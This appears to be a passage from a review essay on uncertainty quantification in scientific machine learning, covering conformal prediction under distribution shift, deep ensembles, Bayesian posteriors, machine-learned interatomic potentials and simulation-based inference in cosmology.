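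No such list is possible for ligands, because the scores aren't comparable between models. The best ipTM threshold in Škrinjar and colleagues' tests was 0.75 for one model and 0.99 for another. A chemist can set a threshold from solved complexes of the same kind, but a high score is weaker evidence when the nearest training example has a different pose. Finding that example requires knowing what the model trained on, which isn't always possible. None of the binding-strength models in *MIRAGE* (2026) came with a stated cutoff date for its binding data.

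A confidence threshold can't account for conditions that aren't in the model's input. AlphaFold 2's input doesn't include ligands, metal ions or temperature, so a change in any of them can't lower its score. The newer models accept ligands and ions, but the user still has to know which ones are present in the cell.

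## Does a conformal guarantee survive a change in the data?

AlphaFold's confidence scores are the network's own estimates and come without a guarantee. Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and collaborators pioneered in the early 2000s, provides one for any predictor, even if its users don't know how it works or whether it is accurate. This looks like a strong answer to Scorzato's worry about models whose assumptions nobody can review, although the guarantee does need a single assumption about the data, that new cases are like the old ones.

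### Why the intervals have the promised coverage

The most common version is split conformal prediction. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, describe a procedure with four steps:

1. Train the predictor on part of the data, then leave it unchanged.
2. Run it on the calibration data and record the size of each error, ignoring whether the prediction was too high or too low.
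3. Sort the *n* errors from smallest to largest. For a target coverage of 1 − *α*, pick the error in position (1 − *α*)(*n* + 1), rounded up.
4. For each new case, give an interval that extends by that amount on both sides of the prediction.

Suppose a laboratory has 99 calibration proteins with known unfolding temperatures and wants 90% coverage. The 90th smallest error sets the interval, because 0.9 × (99 + 1) = 90. If that error is 4 °C and the prediction for a new protein is 61 °C, the interval runs from 57 °C to 65 °C.

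The proof assumes that the cases are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. Independent draws from one unchanging source meet this condition, but yearly temperatures from a warming century do not, because the warm years tend to come last.

The new protein's error is not yet known. If the 100 cases are exchangeable and no two errors are equal, the new error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when it is sorted together with the 99 calibration errors. The interval contains the true temperature if the new error is no larger than the 90th smallest calibration error, which means it is among the 90 smallest of all 100 errors. The chance of that is 90%.

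The argument does not depend on the predictor's accuracy. A poor predictor makes large errors on the calibration data and so gets wide intervals. Too few calibration cases also widen the intervals. With eight cases and a 90% target, step 3 requires the ninth smallest of eight errors, which does not exist, so the method has to give an infinitely wide interval.

The 90% coverage is an average over both new cases and the calibration sets a laboratory might have drawn. A laboratory whose 99 calibration cases happen to have unusually small errors will get less than 90% coverage from then on. The standard deviation of coverage across calibration sets of 99 cases is about three percentage points, and it shrinks as the sets get larger.

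Exchangeability is far shorter to state than the billions of weights that worry Scorzato, and anyone can read it. But it is partly about cases nobody has seen yet, so the calibration data can't confirm it. If it fails, coverage can fall well below the target. Suppose the errors follow a normal distribution centred on zero, and their standard deviation doubles after calibration. With a 90% target and a large calibration set, the interval extends 1.645 of the original standard deviations either side of the prediction. That is only 0.82 of the new standard deviations, so the interval covers 59% of cases.

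| Spread of errors in use, compared with calibration | Coverage |
|---|---|
| half | 99.9% |
| the same | 90% |
| 1.5 times | 73% |
| double | 59% |
| triple | 42% |

The user sees intervals of the same width in every row. To find out which row applies, somebody has to measure new outcomes.

### Coverage for one patient or one molecule

Even when the data don't change, the guarantee is only marginal, meaning that it holds on average across all cases. In an example from Barber and colleagues, a doctor's predicted ranges for how far a drug will lower blood pressure could be right for 95% of all patients but wrong for every patient under 25. A young patient would want conditional coverage, which is a 95% chance that the range is right for someone with exactly their age, history and symptoms.

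Vovk, and later Lei and Wasserman, proved that no method can guarantee coverage at each individual input for all possible data distributions and still give useful intervals. When inputs vary continuously, any method with this guarantee must produce intervals of infinite average length at almost every input. The calibration data almost never contain the exact input in question, and without further assumptions the outcome there could be completely unlike the outcomes nearby. Assuming that outcomes change smoothly with the inputs would help, but that is an assumption about the phenomenon, and conformal prediction was attractive because it did not require such assumptions.

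Barber and colleagues then tried a weaker guarantee, 95% coverage within every group that makes up at least a tenth of the population. One crude way to achieve this is to aim for 99.5% coverage overall. The misses then make up at most 0.5% of all cases, and even if they all fell within a single tenth of the population, that group would still have 95% coverage. Barber and colleagues proved that no method can do essentially better. If errors are normal, the intervals have to be about 43% wider than ordinary 95% intervals, which many users could accept. For groups as small as 1%, the target becomes 99.95%, the intervals are 78% wider, and the laboratory needs at least 1,999 calibration cases to get a finite interval. The increase in width is even larger when a few errors are very large.

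People can get much narrower intervals if they choose the groups in advance and calibrate each one separately. *A Quiet Failure in Calibrated Virtual Screening* (2026) shows how much separate calibration can matter, using a dataset of compounds that either can or can't cross from the blood into the brain. Ordinary conformal prediction gives each compound a set of possible labels, and for the minority of compounds that can't cross, this set contained the right label only 64.8% of the time. On compounds whose molecular cores were absent from both training and calibration, the figure was 61.3%, and it ranged from 38% to 80% depending on which cores the researchers held out.

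Calibrating the classes separately raised that 61.3% to 94.1%. This version includes or excludes the label "can't cross" by comparing the new compound only with calibration compounds that can't cross. No theorem guaranteed the improvement, because the new cores broke exchangeability, but it appeared in all ten splits that the researchers tried.

Somebody still has to choose the groups. A biologist who knows that membrane proteins behave differently can calibrate them separately, but can't do this for a difference that no one has thought of. As Sullivan would expect, choosing the groups requires knowledge of the proteins or patients, not of the network's weights.

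### Correcting for a change in the inputs

Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, extended the guarantee to covariate shift, where the mix of inputs changes but their relation to the outcome doesn't. The user weights each calibration error by its input's likelihood ratio, which is the input's probability in use divided by its probability in the calibration data, and then computes the interval from the weighted errors.

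Suppose that 90% of the calibration proteins are soluble and 10% are membrane proteins, but half of the proteins in use are membrane proteins. A soluble protein gets a weight of 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, and a membrane protein gets 0.5/0.1, or 5. Each membrane protein's error therefore counts nine times as much as a soluble protein's. If errors are normal and twice as spread out for membrane proteins, a large calibration set would give these results:

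| Method | Soluble proteins | Membrane proteins | All cases in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unweighted | 93% | 63% | 78% |
| Weighted | 99% | 81% | 90% |

Weighting makes every interval about 44% wider and restores average coverage, but it doesn't restore coverage for membrane proteins. That would require calibrating them separately or using an error measure that adapts to the kind of protein.

Weighting also reduces the effective size of the calibration set. *Conformal Predictive Systems Under Covariate Shift* (2024) describes a common rule of thumb for converting a weighted sample into an equivalent number of equally weighted cases. In this example, a calibration set of 90 soluble and 9 membrane proteins is equivalent to about 36 cases instead of 99, so the coverage a particular laboratory gets depends more on chance.

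The correction works only where the calibration data overlap with the cases in use, a condition that *JAWS* (2022) states formally. If the calibration set contains no membrane proteins, no weighting can make up for their absence. If it contains only a few, the method has a built-in way to abstain. It also gives the new case a weight and treats its unknown error as infinite, so a 90% interval becomes infinitely wide if the new case has more than 10% of the total weight. The user then knows to turn to the fallback.

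This safeguard depends on knowing the likelihood ratio. Users usually have to estimate it, for example by training a classifier to tell calibration inputs from new ones, and a bad estimate can make a strange protein look ordinary. In *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022) add that a user who weights the data by a mistaken ratio loses the guarantee even if the data haven't changed, a case in which the ordinary method would have kept it.

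Under concept shift, even a perfect likelihood ratio for the inputs doesn't help. Suppose antibiotic resistance spreads while the patients and their symptoms stay the same. For the model that predicts which infections an antibiotic will cure, every likelihood ratio is then 1, so the weighted method gives exactly the same intervals as the ordinary one. The calibration errors are out of date, and reweighting them doesn't update them. Correct weights would have to reflect how probable each *pair* of input and outcome is now. Finding them would require knowing how outcomes now depend on inputs, which is what the user wanted the predictor for.

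A change in only the mix of outcomes is an exception, provided cases with the same outcome look the same as before. Users can then estimate the new mix from unlabelled cases and weight the calibration cases by outcome. *Conformal Prediction for Molecular Properties under Label Shift* (2026) reports that, for predictions of compounds' solubility in water, this brought coverage back towards its target without retraining the model.

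### A limit on how much coverage can be lost

Barber and colleagues also worked out what remains of the guarantee when nobody knows how the data have changed. In their method, the user chooses a weight between 0 and 1 for each calibration case before seeing the data, usually giving recent cases more weight. For example, if each case counts 1% less than the one after it, a case from 69 steps ago counts half as much as a new one.

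The theorem measures change by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. It is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they don't overlap at all. For each calibration case, imagine swapping it with the new case and ask how far this changes the distribution of the whole list of errors. Call that distance *d*. Then:

coverage ≥ 1 − *α* − (weighted average of the distances *d*)

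This average also includes the new case, with a weight of 1 and a distance of 0. If the data are exchangeable, swapping two cases does not change the joint distribution, so all the distances are 0 and the original guarantee holds. The theorem requires no assumption about the kind of shift, so it applies to concept shift as well.

In the example where the spread of normally distributed errors doubles, the distance between the old and new distributions of a single error is about 0.32. For independent cases, *d* can't exceed twice this distance minus its square, or about 0.54. With equal weights and 99 calibration cases, the theorem then guarantees coverage of at least 36%, while the true coverage is about 59%. The bound is loose, and a user can calculate it only if they know how much the errors have changed. Barber and colleagues accept that the result is useful only to people who already have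 some idea of how their data are likely to drift.

When data drift gradually, a rough idea of how they are changing may be enough to keep coverage near its target. On records of Australian electricity use, coverage from ordinary conformal intervals fell far below the 90% target over a long period, but giving recent data more weight kept it close to the target. This weighting widens the intervals because fewer cases count. If every old case had zero weight, all the intervals would be infinite, so no coverage would be lost.

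The distances in the theorem depend on the predictor's errors and not directly on its inputs. Even a large change in the inputs does not reduce coverage if the predictor ignores the inputs that changed. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) makes the same point about every type of shift. Monitoring the inputs can therefore detect a change without showing whether coverage has fallen.

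### Eight business predictions during the pandemic

Lee (2026), in *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift*, used the start of the COVID-19 pandemic to test how an abrupt change in the data affects coverage. The eight tasks were to fill in details of orders in a company's sales records, such as the payment terms or the supplying plant. Lee trained gradient-boosted trees, which add together many small decision trees, on orders from before February 2020, then used half of the orders from February to July for calibration and the other half as a check. The main test was on orders after July. The target coverage was 90%, and each figure below is an average over 50 models that differed only in their random seed.

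| Task | Possible answers | Coverage, February to July 2020 | Coverage after July 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment terms | 137 | 90.8% | 13.7% |
| Shipping condition | 45 | 93.5% | 21.8% |
| Sales group | 459 | 83.6% | 12.4% |
| Shipping point | 69 | 91.2% | 72.7% |
| Delivery terms (item) | 13 | 95.0% | 83.7% |
| Plant | 35 | 92.0% | 81.4% |
| Delivery terms (whole order) | 13 | 95.5% | 87.0% |
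| Sales office | 25 | 99.9% | 99.9% |

Coverage fell by between 0.1 and 77.1 percentage points. (An earlier version of the study, *Conformal Prediction Under Distribution Shift* (2026), gave the range as 0 to 86.7.) When Lee repeated the test using only data from 2018 and 2019, no task lost more than 2 points, so ordinary drift can't explain the larger drops.

Standard tests for distribution shift detected a change in all eight tasks but couldn't distinguish the tasks that failed badly from those that were fine. The models' own uncertainty was misleading. In the three tasks that failed most badly, the models became more confident after July, so a system set to abstain when unsure would have abstained less often. For shipping condition, the average number of suggested answers fell from seven to three while coverage fell sharply.

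The random seed mattered too, much as it did for the networks that D'Amour and colleagues trained. At least half of the shipping-point models kept their coverage at about 90%, but lower coverage in the others brought the average down to 72.7%. Before July, the models' coverage had differed by only about one percentage point.

Lee found that heavy reliance on a single input was a warning sign available in advance. The most important input accounted for 47–54% of a model's total reliance on its inputs in the four tasks that lost more than 15 points, and 24–43% in the other four. According to the earlier version, the shipping-condition and sales-group models relied most on the order's document number, and new orders have new numbers. Anyone who saw that would have had reason to expect trouble, which supports Rudin's case for being able to see what a model uses.

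The support is limited because the warning sign worked much less well for other kinds of model. When Lee trained small neural networks on the same tasks, two of them spread their reliance widely and still lost 61 and 78 points. Most opaque predictors in science are neural networks, so finding that one spreads its reliance widely would give a scientist little reassurance.

Retraining the models every three months helped only partly. In Lee's earlier version, it raised average coverage for shipping condition from 22.2% to 41.1%, still less than half of the target. With monthly retraining, coverage averaged 32.0% and was 0.6% in one month, though the difference between the two schedules could have been chance. A conformal method that adjusts its target as outcomes arrive didn't help.

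A different way of building the sets reduced the loss for the sales group from 73.5 to 10.4 points in a smaller run of ten seeds. But its sets contained an average of 232 of the 459 possible answers, so they ruled out only about half.

### Molecules with new cores

The pandemic changed many things at once. Srivastava and Kassetty (2026), in *Abstention Spends Its Budget on Local Label Variance More Than on Novelty*, isolated the effect of the calibration data. They trained a model to predict lipophilicity, which is how readily a compound dissolves in fat rather than water, and tested it on molecules whose cores, or scaffolds, were not in its training data. They kept the model and test molecules fixed and changed only the source of the calibration molecules.

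Intervals meant to contain the true value for 90% of molecules with new scaffolds did so for 84.1% when they were calibrated on about 440 molecules that shared scaffolds with the training data. When they were calibrated on about 430 molecules with new scaffolds, coverage was 90.4% and the intervals were about 15% wider on average. The model's predictions for new scaffolds were no more accurate in the second case, but the intervals reflected its errors better.

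A loss of six points is small compared with Lee's results, and in a second task, predicting which compounds cross into the brain, coverage stayed above 90% whichever molecules the researchers used. Chemists may often get adequate coverage with the wrong calibration data, but they can't know this beforehand, and correcting the calibration requires several hundred measurements on new scaffolds. Sagadinov and colleagues needed only about 30 solved complexes to recalibrate AlphaFold's scores, but they were fitting a curve and didn't have to satisfy a guarantee.

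The intervals were less useful for deciding when to abstain. In this version of the method, the model first estimates an interval for each molecule, and the conformal step then widens every interval by the same amount. The order of the molecules from narrowest to widest interval stays the same, so a user who abstains on the 20% with the widest intervals abstains on the same molecules with or without the conformal step. Rabanser and Papernot found the same limitation in ordinary recalibration.

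Interval width had little to do with novelty. Wide intervals went mainly to molecules whose nearest relatives in the training data differed widely in lipophilicity. Once Srivastava and Kassetty allowed for that, the link between width and novelty almost disappeared, even though the model's errors on this task were more closely related to novelty. They also simulated a chemist who was looking for the most lipophilic fifth of compounds and could run 124 tests. Choosing the compounds with the highest predictions found a hit 61.5% of the time. First discarding the 20% of compounds with the widest intervals reduced this to 59.1%.

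Conformal methods can also choose which compounds to test while limiting the share of false hits. With a limit of 20%, the share was 30.3% when the calibration molecules had familiar scaffolds, but the results were consistent with the limit when those molecules had new scaffolds.

### Neural simulators of physical equations

Physicists can often produce calibration data for a new situation whenever they like. They usually predict how a wave or a plasma moves by solving equations numerically, which is slow, so they train neural networks to imitate the solver. *Uncertainty Quantification of Surrogate Models using Conformal Prediction* (Gopakumar, Gray and colleagues, 2024) puts conformal error bars on such networks, including some with more than 20 million output values.

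In one test, a network predicted waves in a physical setting different from the one in its training data. A common way to get error bars is to run the network many times with random parts switched off and measure how much the answers vary. In this test, those error bars were far too small. Conformal error bars calibrated on solver runs from the *new* setting had the intended 95% coverage.

The proof requires only that the calibration cases and the new cases be exchangeable, because the predictor is a fixed rule for turning inputs into outputs once training is over. The training data can therefore come from anywhere. A network trained in the wrong setting will make larger errors and get wider error bars, perhaps too wide to be useful, but the bars will still have the right coverage.

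The guarantee applies to each point of the simulated space and time separately. If a forecast has 100 points, each with 95% coverage, and their errors are independent, the chance that all 100 true values lie within their error bars is only 0.6%. Errors at neighbouring points tend to be correlated, so the real chance is usually higher, but the method gives no guarantee for all the points together. The error bars also measure the network's distance from the solver's answer, so if the equations leave out something that matters in a real plasma, it will be missing from both the solver's answer and the network's forecast.

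Running the solver to get calibration data can still take a lot of computation. A later paper, *Calibrated Physics-Informed Uncertainty Quantification* (Gopakumar, Gray and colleagues, 2025), avoids this by checking the network's predictions against the equation itself. For a wave of height *u* moving at speed *c*, the acceleration of *u* equals *c*² times a measure of its curvature. The user calculates both sides from the network's prediction and subtracts one from the other. The difference, called the residual, is zero for the true solution, so the user can measure how far the prediction violates the equation without knowing the solution. After a change of setting, the user can recalibrate by running only the network.

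The method of Gopakumar and colleagues requires a known law. Nobody has one for protein folding, or for whether a compound will cross into the brain, so those fields still need measured outcomes. The method also provides a different guarantee. Gopakumar and colleagues state that it bounds the residuals of the predictions and does not guarantee that the true solution lies within the bounds.

A prediction can have a small residual and still have a large error. Still water satisfies the wave equation exactly, so a prediction of still water has a residual of zero even if somebody has just thrown in a stone. Checking the starting conditions as well would catch that mistake, but not the gradual build-up of small ones. For example, a quantity that grows at a rate equal to its own size stays at 0 if it starts there. A prediction that also starts at 0 but has a constant residual of 0.01 reaches about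 220 by time 10.

The team also uses the residuals to decide when to abstain. One version of the method takes the largest scaled residual in a prediction and sends the prediction to the numerical solver if that residual exceeds the calibrated limit. Because the limit comes from the network's own residuals, a 90% target accepts about 90% of predictions in whatever setting the user has calibrated for, however badly the network does there. An engineer who wants to reject bad predictions, and not just the worst tenth, has to decide separately how large a violation of the equation is tolerable.

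## Do ensembles and Bayesian posteriors show their own errors?

Conformal error bars depend on measured outcomes, which a scientist may not have for a new kind of molecule or galaxy. Ensembles and Bayesian posteriors seem to avoid this problem because they estimate each case's uncertainty from the predictor itself. Both compare many models that fit the training data and treat disagreement among their predictions as epistemic uncertainty. How well this works in a new setting depends on whether the models make different errors there.

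### How an ensemble measures uncertainty

Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, gave the standard recipe. A developer trains several networks on the same data, each from different random starting weights, and averages their predictions. The spread of the predictions is the measure of epistemic uncertainty. (The original recipe also trained the networks on slightly altered inputs, to make their predictions smoother.)

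Networks trained from different starting points behave differently on unfamiliar data. D'Amour's team saw this as a danger, but an ensemble makes use of it. Plentiful training data push the networks towards the same answer, but where data are missing, each network extrapolates differently, so the spread of their predictions should grow.

### Why agreement cannot reveal a shared error

Suppose the members of an ensemble predict *m*₁, *m*₂ and so on, their mean is *m̄*, and the true value is *y*. Each member's error has two parts:

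*mᵢ* − *y* = (*mᵢ* − *m̄*) + (*m̄* − *y*)

Squaring both sides gives the two squared parts plus a cross term, 2(*mᵢ* − *m̄*)(*m̄* − *y*). Averaged over the members, the cross term is zero, because deviations from a mean always add up to zero. That leaves:

average squared error of the members = squared error of their mean + their variance

A user can calculate the variance of an ensemble's predictions without knowing the true value, but not the squared error of their mean. For example, if five members predict 3.0, 3.05, 3.1, 3.15 and 3.2, their mean is 3.1. The table shows the results for three possible true values.

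| True value | Members' average squared error | Squared error of the mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1 | 0.005 | 0 | 0.005 |
| 3.5 | 0.165 | 0.16 | 0.005 |
| 5.0 | 3.615 | 3.61 | 0.005 |

The user sees the same five predictions in every row. If the truth is 5.0, their mean is off by 1.9, about 27 times their standard deviation.

Adding members to an ensemble doesn't reduce the error they share. If each member's error is a shared part plus an independent part, averaging over more members shrinks only the independent part. Networks trained on the same data can easily share errors, because their training data has the same gaps and faulty labels, and they usually have the same architecture.

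The identity also implies that the squared error of the mean is never larger than the members' average squared error, because a variance can't be negative. Averaging is therefore worthwhile even when the spread doesn't indicate how large the error is.

### Posteriors over a network's weights

A Bayesian approach replaces the ensemble's handful of networks with every possible setting of one network's weights. The calculation is the same as for Bengio's posterior over readable theories, except that nobody can read the weight settings.

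Nobody can compute the Bayesian average exactly for a modern network. Some methods approximate it by drawing samples from the posterior in a long random walk through the possible weights, and others fit a simpler distribution to the posterior. Dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during each prediction, is a substitute that needs less computation. *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) describes deep ensembles as another approximation, and says they work best in practice for models too large for the sampling and fitting methods.

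In 2019, Ovadia and colleagues compared several of these methods in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, using test data shifted progressively further from the training data. Every method's calibration got worse as the shift grew. Deep ensembles generally performed best under shift, and about five members gave most of the benefit. Good calibration on ordinary test data poorly predicted calibration after the shift.

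One possible explanation was that the approximations were too crude. Izmailov and colleagues tested this in their 2021 paper *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, using an enormous amount of computation to closely approximate the exact posterior for fairly small networks. This closer approximation did very well on ordinary test photographs, but it did worse than a single network trained in the usual way on some kinds of corrupted photographs.

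They explained why in a second paper that year, *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*. Suppose that 100 pixels at the edge of every training photograph are black, with a value of 0. The weights attached to those pixels never affect the output in training, so the data contain no evidence about them, and their posterior is as wide as their prior. If noise in a new photograph gives each of these pixels a value of 0.3, and the prior gives each weight a standard deviation of 1, the 100 pixels together add a random amount with a standard deviation of 3 to the signal inside each sampled network, which could swamp a genuine signal of size 1.

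In a linear model, these random amounts would cancel out of the average prediction and only widen the error bars, which would be reasonable for unfamiliar input. They generally don't cancel in a network with nonlinear layers, so the average prediction can change too. Ordinary training usually penalises large weights, which pushes the unused weights towards zero, so the network ignores the noise. The same problem arises when pixels vary in training but keep a fixed relation to one another. The exact posterior under that prior has this flaw, so a better approximation would not remove it.

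### When every candidate is wrong

The black pixels left the posterior too wide in one direction. Misspecification has the opposite effect. Perez, Subramanyam and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Misspecified Machine Learned Interatomic Potentials*, write the standard posterior for a setting of the weights as its prior multiplied by:

exp(−*N* × *E* / *ε*²)

*N* is the number of training cases, *E* is the average squared error on them, and *ε* sets the assumed size of the noise. If *ε*² = 0.1 and two settings have equal priors but average squared errors of 0.010 and 0.011, the better setting gets 2.7 times the weight of the other with 100 training cases. With 1,000 cases it gets about 22,000 times the weight, although its error is only slightly lower and both settings may be wrong.

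As data accumulate, the posterior therefore narrows to whichever candidate is least wrong, which statisticians call the pseudo-true value (Kelly, Warne and colleagues, 2025, *Simulation-based Bayesian inference under model misspecification*). Suppose the true relation is *y* = *x*², and someone fits straight lines to measurements taken evenly between *x* = 0 and *x* = 1. The best-fitting line is *y* = *x* − 1/6. At *x* = 2 it predicts 1.83, while the truth is 4. If the measurement noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, the posterior standard deviation of the line's value at *x* = 2 is about 0.053 after 100 measurements and 0.0053 after 10,000. The error stays at 2.17, which is about 41 posterior standard deviations after 100 measurements and about 410 after 10,000.

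### Forces between atoms

Chemists can check an ensemble outside its training range more easily than most scientists can, because they can calculate the answers its predictions should match. An interatomic potential is a function that takes an arrangement of atoms and returns its energy and the force on each atom. Machine-learned potentials are trained to reproduce the results of density functional theory (DFT), a standard quantum-mechanical method that is accurate but slow. Chemists can run DFT on new arrangements to check a potential's predictions, and DFT is the natural fallback when a potential abstains.

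Kurniawan, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative study of ensemble-based uncertainty quantification methods for neural network interatomic potentials*, built four kinds of ensemble for carbon, each with 100 members. Each kind varied one thing between members, which was either the starting weights, the random resample of the training data, the parts of the network that dropout switched off, or the stage of training at which members were saved. The data were 4,788 atomic arrangements of diamond, graphite and graphene (single or double sheets of carbon). On held-out arrangements of the same sort, the typical spread of the members' predictions was about as large as the typical error, but for most ensembles the spread correlated only weakly with the size of the error on individual predictions.

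The team then stretched and squeezed each crystal beyond the training range and compared the predicted energies with DFT. For diamond, most of the DFT energies were more than one standard deviation from the prediction. Stretching diamond should raise its energy, but the predicted energy levelled off. The training data included 759 arrangements of diamond, so a user who checked only whether diamond was in the training data would have been reassured.

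As the team pushed the crystals further from the training data, the spread at first grew more slowly than the error, then levelled off or shrank while the error kept growing. This happened with all four kinds of ensemble and all three forms of carbon. For graphene, one ensemble's spread was larger when the repeating unit of the crystal was 2.3 Å wide than when it was squeezed to 2.0 Å, much further from the training data. A model set to abstain above a certain spread could therefore abstain at 2.3 Å but still make a prediction at 2.0 Å.

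Kurniawan and colleagues can't fully explain the overconfidence. The networks' internal units level off at extreme values, which could make the ensemble members' outputs similar. But the units were also at their extremes for ordinary graphene, where the predictions were good. Switching off more of the network widened the spread of predictions, but with 80% switched off, the network could no longer fit the shape of the energy curve. A second, more modern type of network was overconfident in the same way.

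Spread can be a weak guide to error inside the training range too. Mehdi, Cho and Isayev (2026), in *Knowing when to trust machine-learned interatomic potentials*, tested an ensemble of four networks on 3.76 million held-out molecules. The rank correlation between spread and error was only 0.229. When they labelled the half of the predictions with the larger spread "unreliable", 57.6% of the labels were right, compared with 60% if they had called every prediction reliable.

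That comparison makes the ensemble look slightly worse than it was. Only 40% of the predictions were unreliable by the team's standard, so a rule that always rejects half of all predictions would get 50% right with a random ordering and 90% with a perfect one. The spread carried a little information about which predictions were unreliable. Mehdi and colleagues were also proposing a rival method, a small classifier trained on the network's known errors, which got 71.6% right.

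In October 2026, Schmid, Setzer and Scheurer reported how this changes with unfamiliar data in *Towards Out-of-Distribution Uncertainty Quantification for Machine-Learned Interatomic Potentials via Pre-Training*. They tested a kind of ensemble that needs less compute, made of several small output layers on top of one network. On familiar materials, the rank correlation between spread and error reached 0.64, and the error bars were well calibrated after a conformal adjustment. They then predicted how strongly molecules stick to surfaces, using seven datasets unlike the training data. With one version of the potential, the correlation was negative on four of the seven, so abstaining where the spread was largest would have tended to remove the better predictions.

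A newer potential and more training data for the ensemble reduced the number of negative correlations from four to one. Training the uncertainty estimators further on examples from the new datasets made the correlations positive even on the hardest dataset, but this requires the DFT calculations the user hoped to avoid.

### Building an ensemble for misspecification

Perez and colleagues tried to make the spread reflect the model's own limitations. They used a potential for tungsten that was too simple for any single setting of its parameters to fit all the training data. For each energy or force in that data, they found the setting that matched it exactly while fitting the rest as well as possible. They then sampled 500 potentials from a box drawn around all these settings. The size of the box shows how much the model has to compromise between data points.

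On test data, the true value fell outside the range of the 500 predictions for only 2.1% of energies and 3.3% of forces. The range also contained the DFT values for properties that the team had not used for training, such as the energies of 13 crystal structures. For the energies of tungsten surfaces, the spread was about four times the actual error, so a user would have abstained more often than necessary.

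This method needs far more data than parameters, and its simplest form needs a model whose output is a weighted sum of fixed features. Researchers can apply it to the last layer of a large neural potential, but *Physics Informed Priors for Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials with Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) found the resulting uncertainty estimates overly cautious. Requiring the sampled potentials to agree with well-measured properties of the material, such as its stiffness, narrowed the spread of their predictions without adding more networks.

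### Physical constants from simulations

Astronomers often have a simulator that turns a physical quantity, such as the density of matter in the universe, into artificial observations. They want to infer the quantity from real observations, but have no usable formula for how probable each observation is for a given value. In simulation-based inference, they run the simulator many times with different values and typically train a network to turn observations into a posterior over the physical quantity, not over the network's weights.

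The usual check is a coverage test:

1. Draw a value from the prior.
2. Run the simulator with that value to produce artificial data.
3. Use the network to find the smallest region that holds 90% of the posterior.
4. Record whether the region contains the value from step 1, and repeat with new values.

If a network is calibrated, about 90% of its 90% credible regions will contain the true value. Hermans, Delaunoy and colleagues (2021) tested this in *A Trust Crisis In Simulation-Based Inference* on seven problems, including measuring the masses of colliding black holes from gravitational waves. Every method they tried was overconfident on at least one problem. They argue that overconfidence does more harm than excessive caution, because a region that is too small can lead scientists to rule out the correct value.

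Averaging the posteriors of five networks consistently gave higher coverage than single networks had on average, though coverage was sometimes still too low. This is partly because averaging posteriors that peak in different places produces a wider one. If the networks' posteriors all peaked in the same wrong place, averaging them would not help.

Recent results in cosmology are mixed. *Conservative neural posterior estimation via distributionally robust training* (2026) reports that the standard method was severely overconfident on a well-known set of simulated universes, and that more cautious training brought coverage much closer to its target. *Simulation-based cosmological inference from optically-selected galaxy clusters with Capish* (2026) reports overconfidence only for values near the edge of the training range. In *Cosmology in the Einstein Telescope era* (2026), which concerns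 a planned gravitational-wave detector, coverage over 500 simulations closely matched its target for every quantity. Overconfidence is therefore common but avoidable, at least when the simulator is right.

*Probing Cosmology with Diffusion Models* (2026) gives a clear example of a network's outputs agreeing for a bad reason. The researchers trained an image-generating network on only 64 maps of matter, then had it generate maps for 32 universes with known matter densities. Density estimates from the generated maps were right on average. But for each universe, the network had repeatedly produced nearly the same memorised map, so the error bars were too narrow, by a factor of about 2.5 compared with those from genuine maps. The 95% intervals contained the true density for 16 of the 32 universes, compared with all 32 when the researchers used genuine maps.

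### What a coverage test leaves out

Coverage alone doesn't show that a posterior is informative. Hermans and colleagues point out that a network that ignores the data and always returns the prior passes the coverage test perfectly, like the forecaster who says 22% every day. Coverage also averages over all the values the prior allows. *Coverage is not enough* (2026) shows that a network can pass the test and still give biased answers when the true parameter has a particular value. This matters to cosmologists because the universe has only one density of matter.

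A more basic limit of the coverage test is that all its data are simulated. In *Detecting Model Misspecification in Cosmology with Scale-Dependent Normalizing Flows* (2025), researchers trained networks on one simulation of the universe, Astrid, and tested them on two others that model the physics differently. The networks were well calibrated on new data from Astrid, but mostly overconfident and biased on the other two. The problem got worse when the maps showed finer detail. A cosmologist who had only Astrid would have seen the networks pass the coverage test, but would not have known whether the real universe was more like Astrid or one of the others.

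Comparing simulations with real observations can reveal some of these failures. In a posterior predictive check, the researcher draws values from the posterior, runs the simulator with them and sees whether the output looks like the real data. Kelly and colleagues give an example in which the output could not match the data. Their assumed model implies a variance of 1 + *θ*², which is at least 1 for any *θ*, while the expected variance of the data was about 0.0007. Of the four inference methods applied to this example, two settled near the most sensible value of *θ*, one settled at the edge of the allowed range, and one gave several separate peaks.

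The check cannot detect a flawed simulator if incorrect parameter values let it reproduce the data. Suppose a lamp has a brightness of 100 and dust blocks 20% of its light, but the simulator leaves out dust. The network will estimate a brightness of 80, perhaps with very small error bars. Simulations at 80 will match the observations exactly, so the check will not detect the error.

Disagreement between networks sometimes gives a warning that the coverage test doesn't. *Mitigating Model Misspecification in Simulation-Based Inference for Galaxy Clustering* (2025) describes networks that scored about equally well on simulated data but gave noticeably different posteriors for the real galaxies. The researchers took this as a sign that the simulator was wrong, and tests on other simulators supported that interpretation. But agreement between the networks would not have shown that the simulator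 was right.

### Matching the uncertainty to its use

Trivedi and Nord (2025) argue in *On the Need to Align Intent and Implementation in Uncertainty Quantification* that scientists often calculate an uncertainty for one thing and use it to support a claim about another, which they call "construct drift". For example, chemists report the variance of a deep ensemble as epistemic uncertainty about a molecule, though the variance has no coverage guarantee and few people test its coverage. In other cases, researchers treat an interval for the next observation as one for an underlying physical constant. In simulation-based inference, researchers present a posterior that passed tests on simulations as knowledge about nature.

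Trivedi and Nord want authors to state what they are estimating, what decision the uncertainty is for, and what justifies using it for that decision. They also want three kinds of evidence: a theoretical guarantee, tests in practice, and a fit with what scientists know about the system. These requirements may be too strict for modest uses. A chemist who only wants to know which predictions to check first can do without a guarantee if tests on similar molecules show that a larger spread usually means a larger error.

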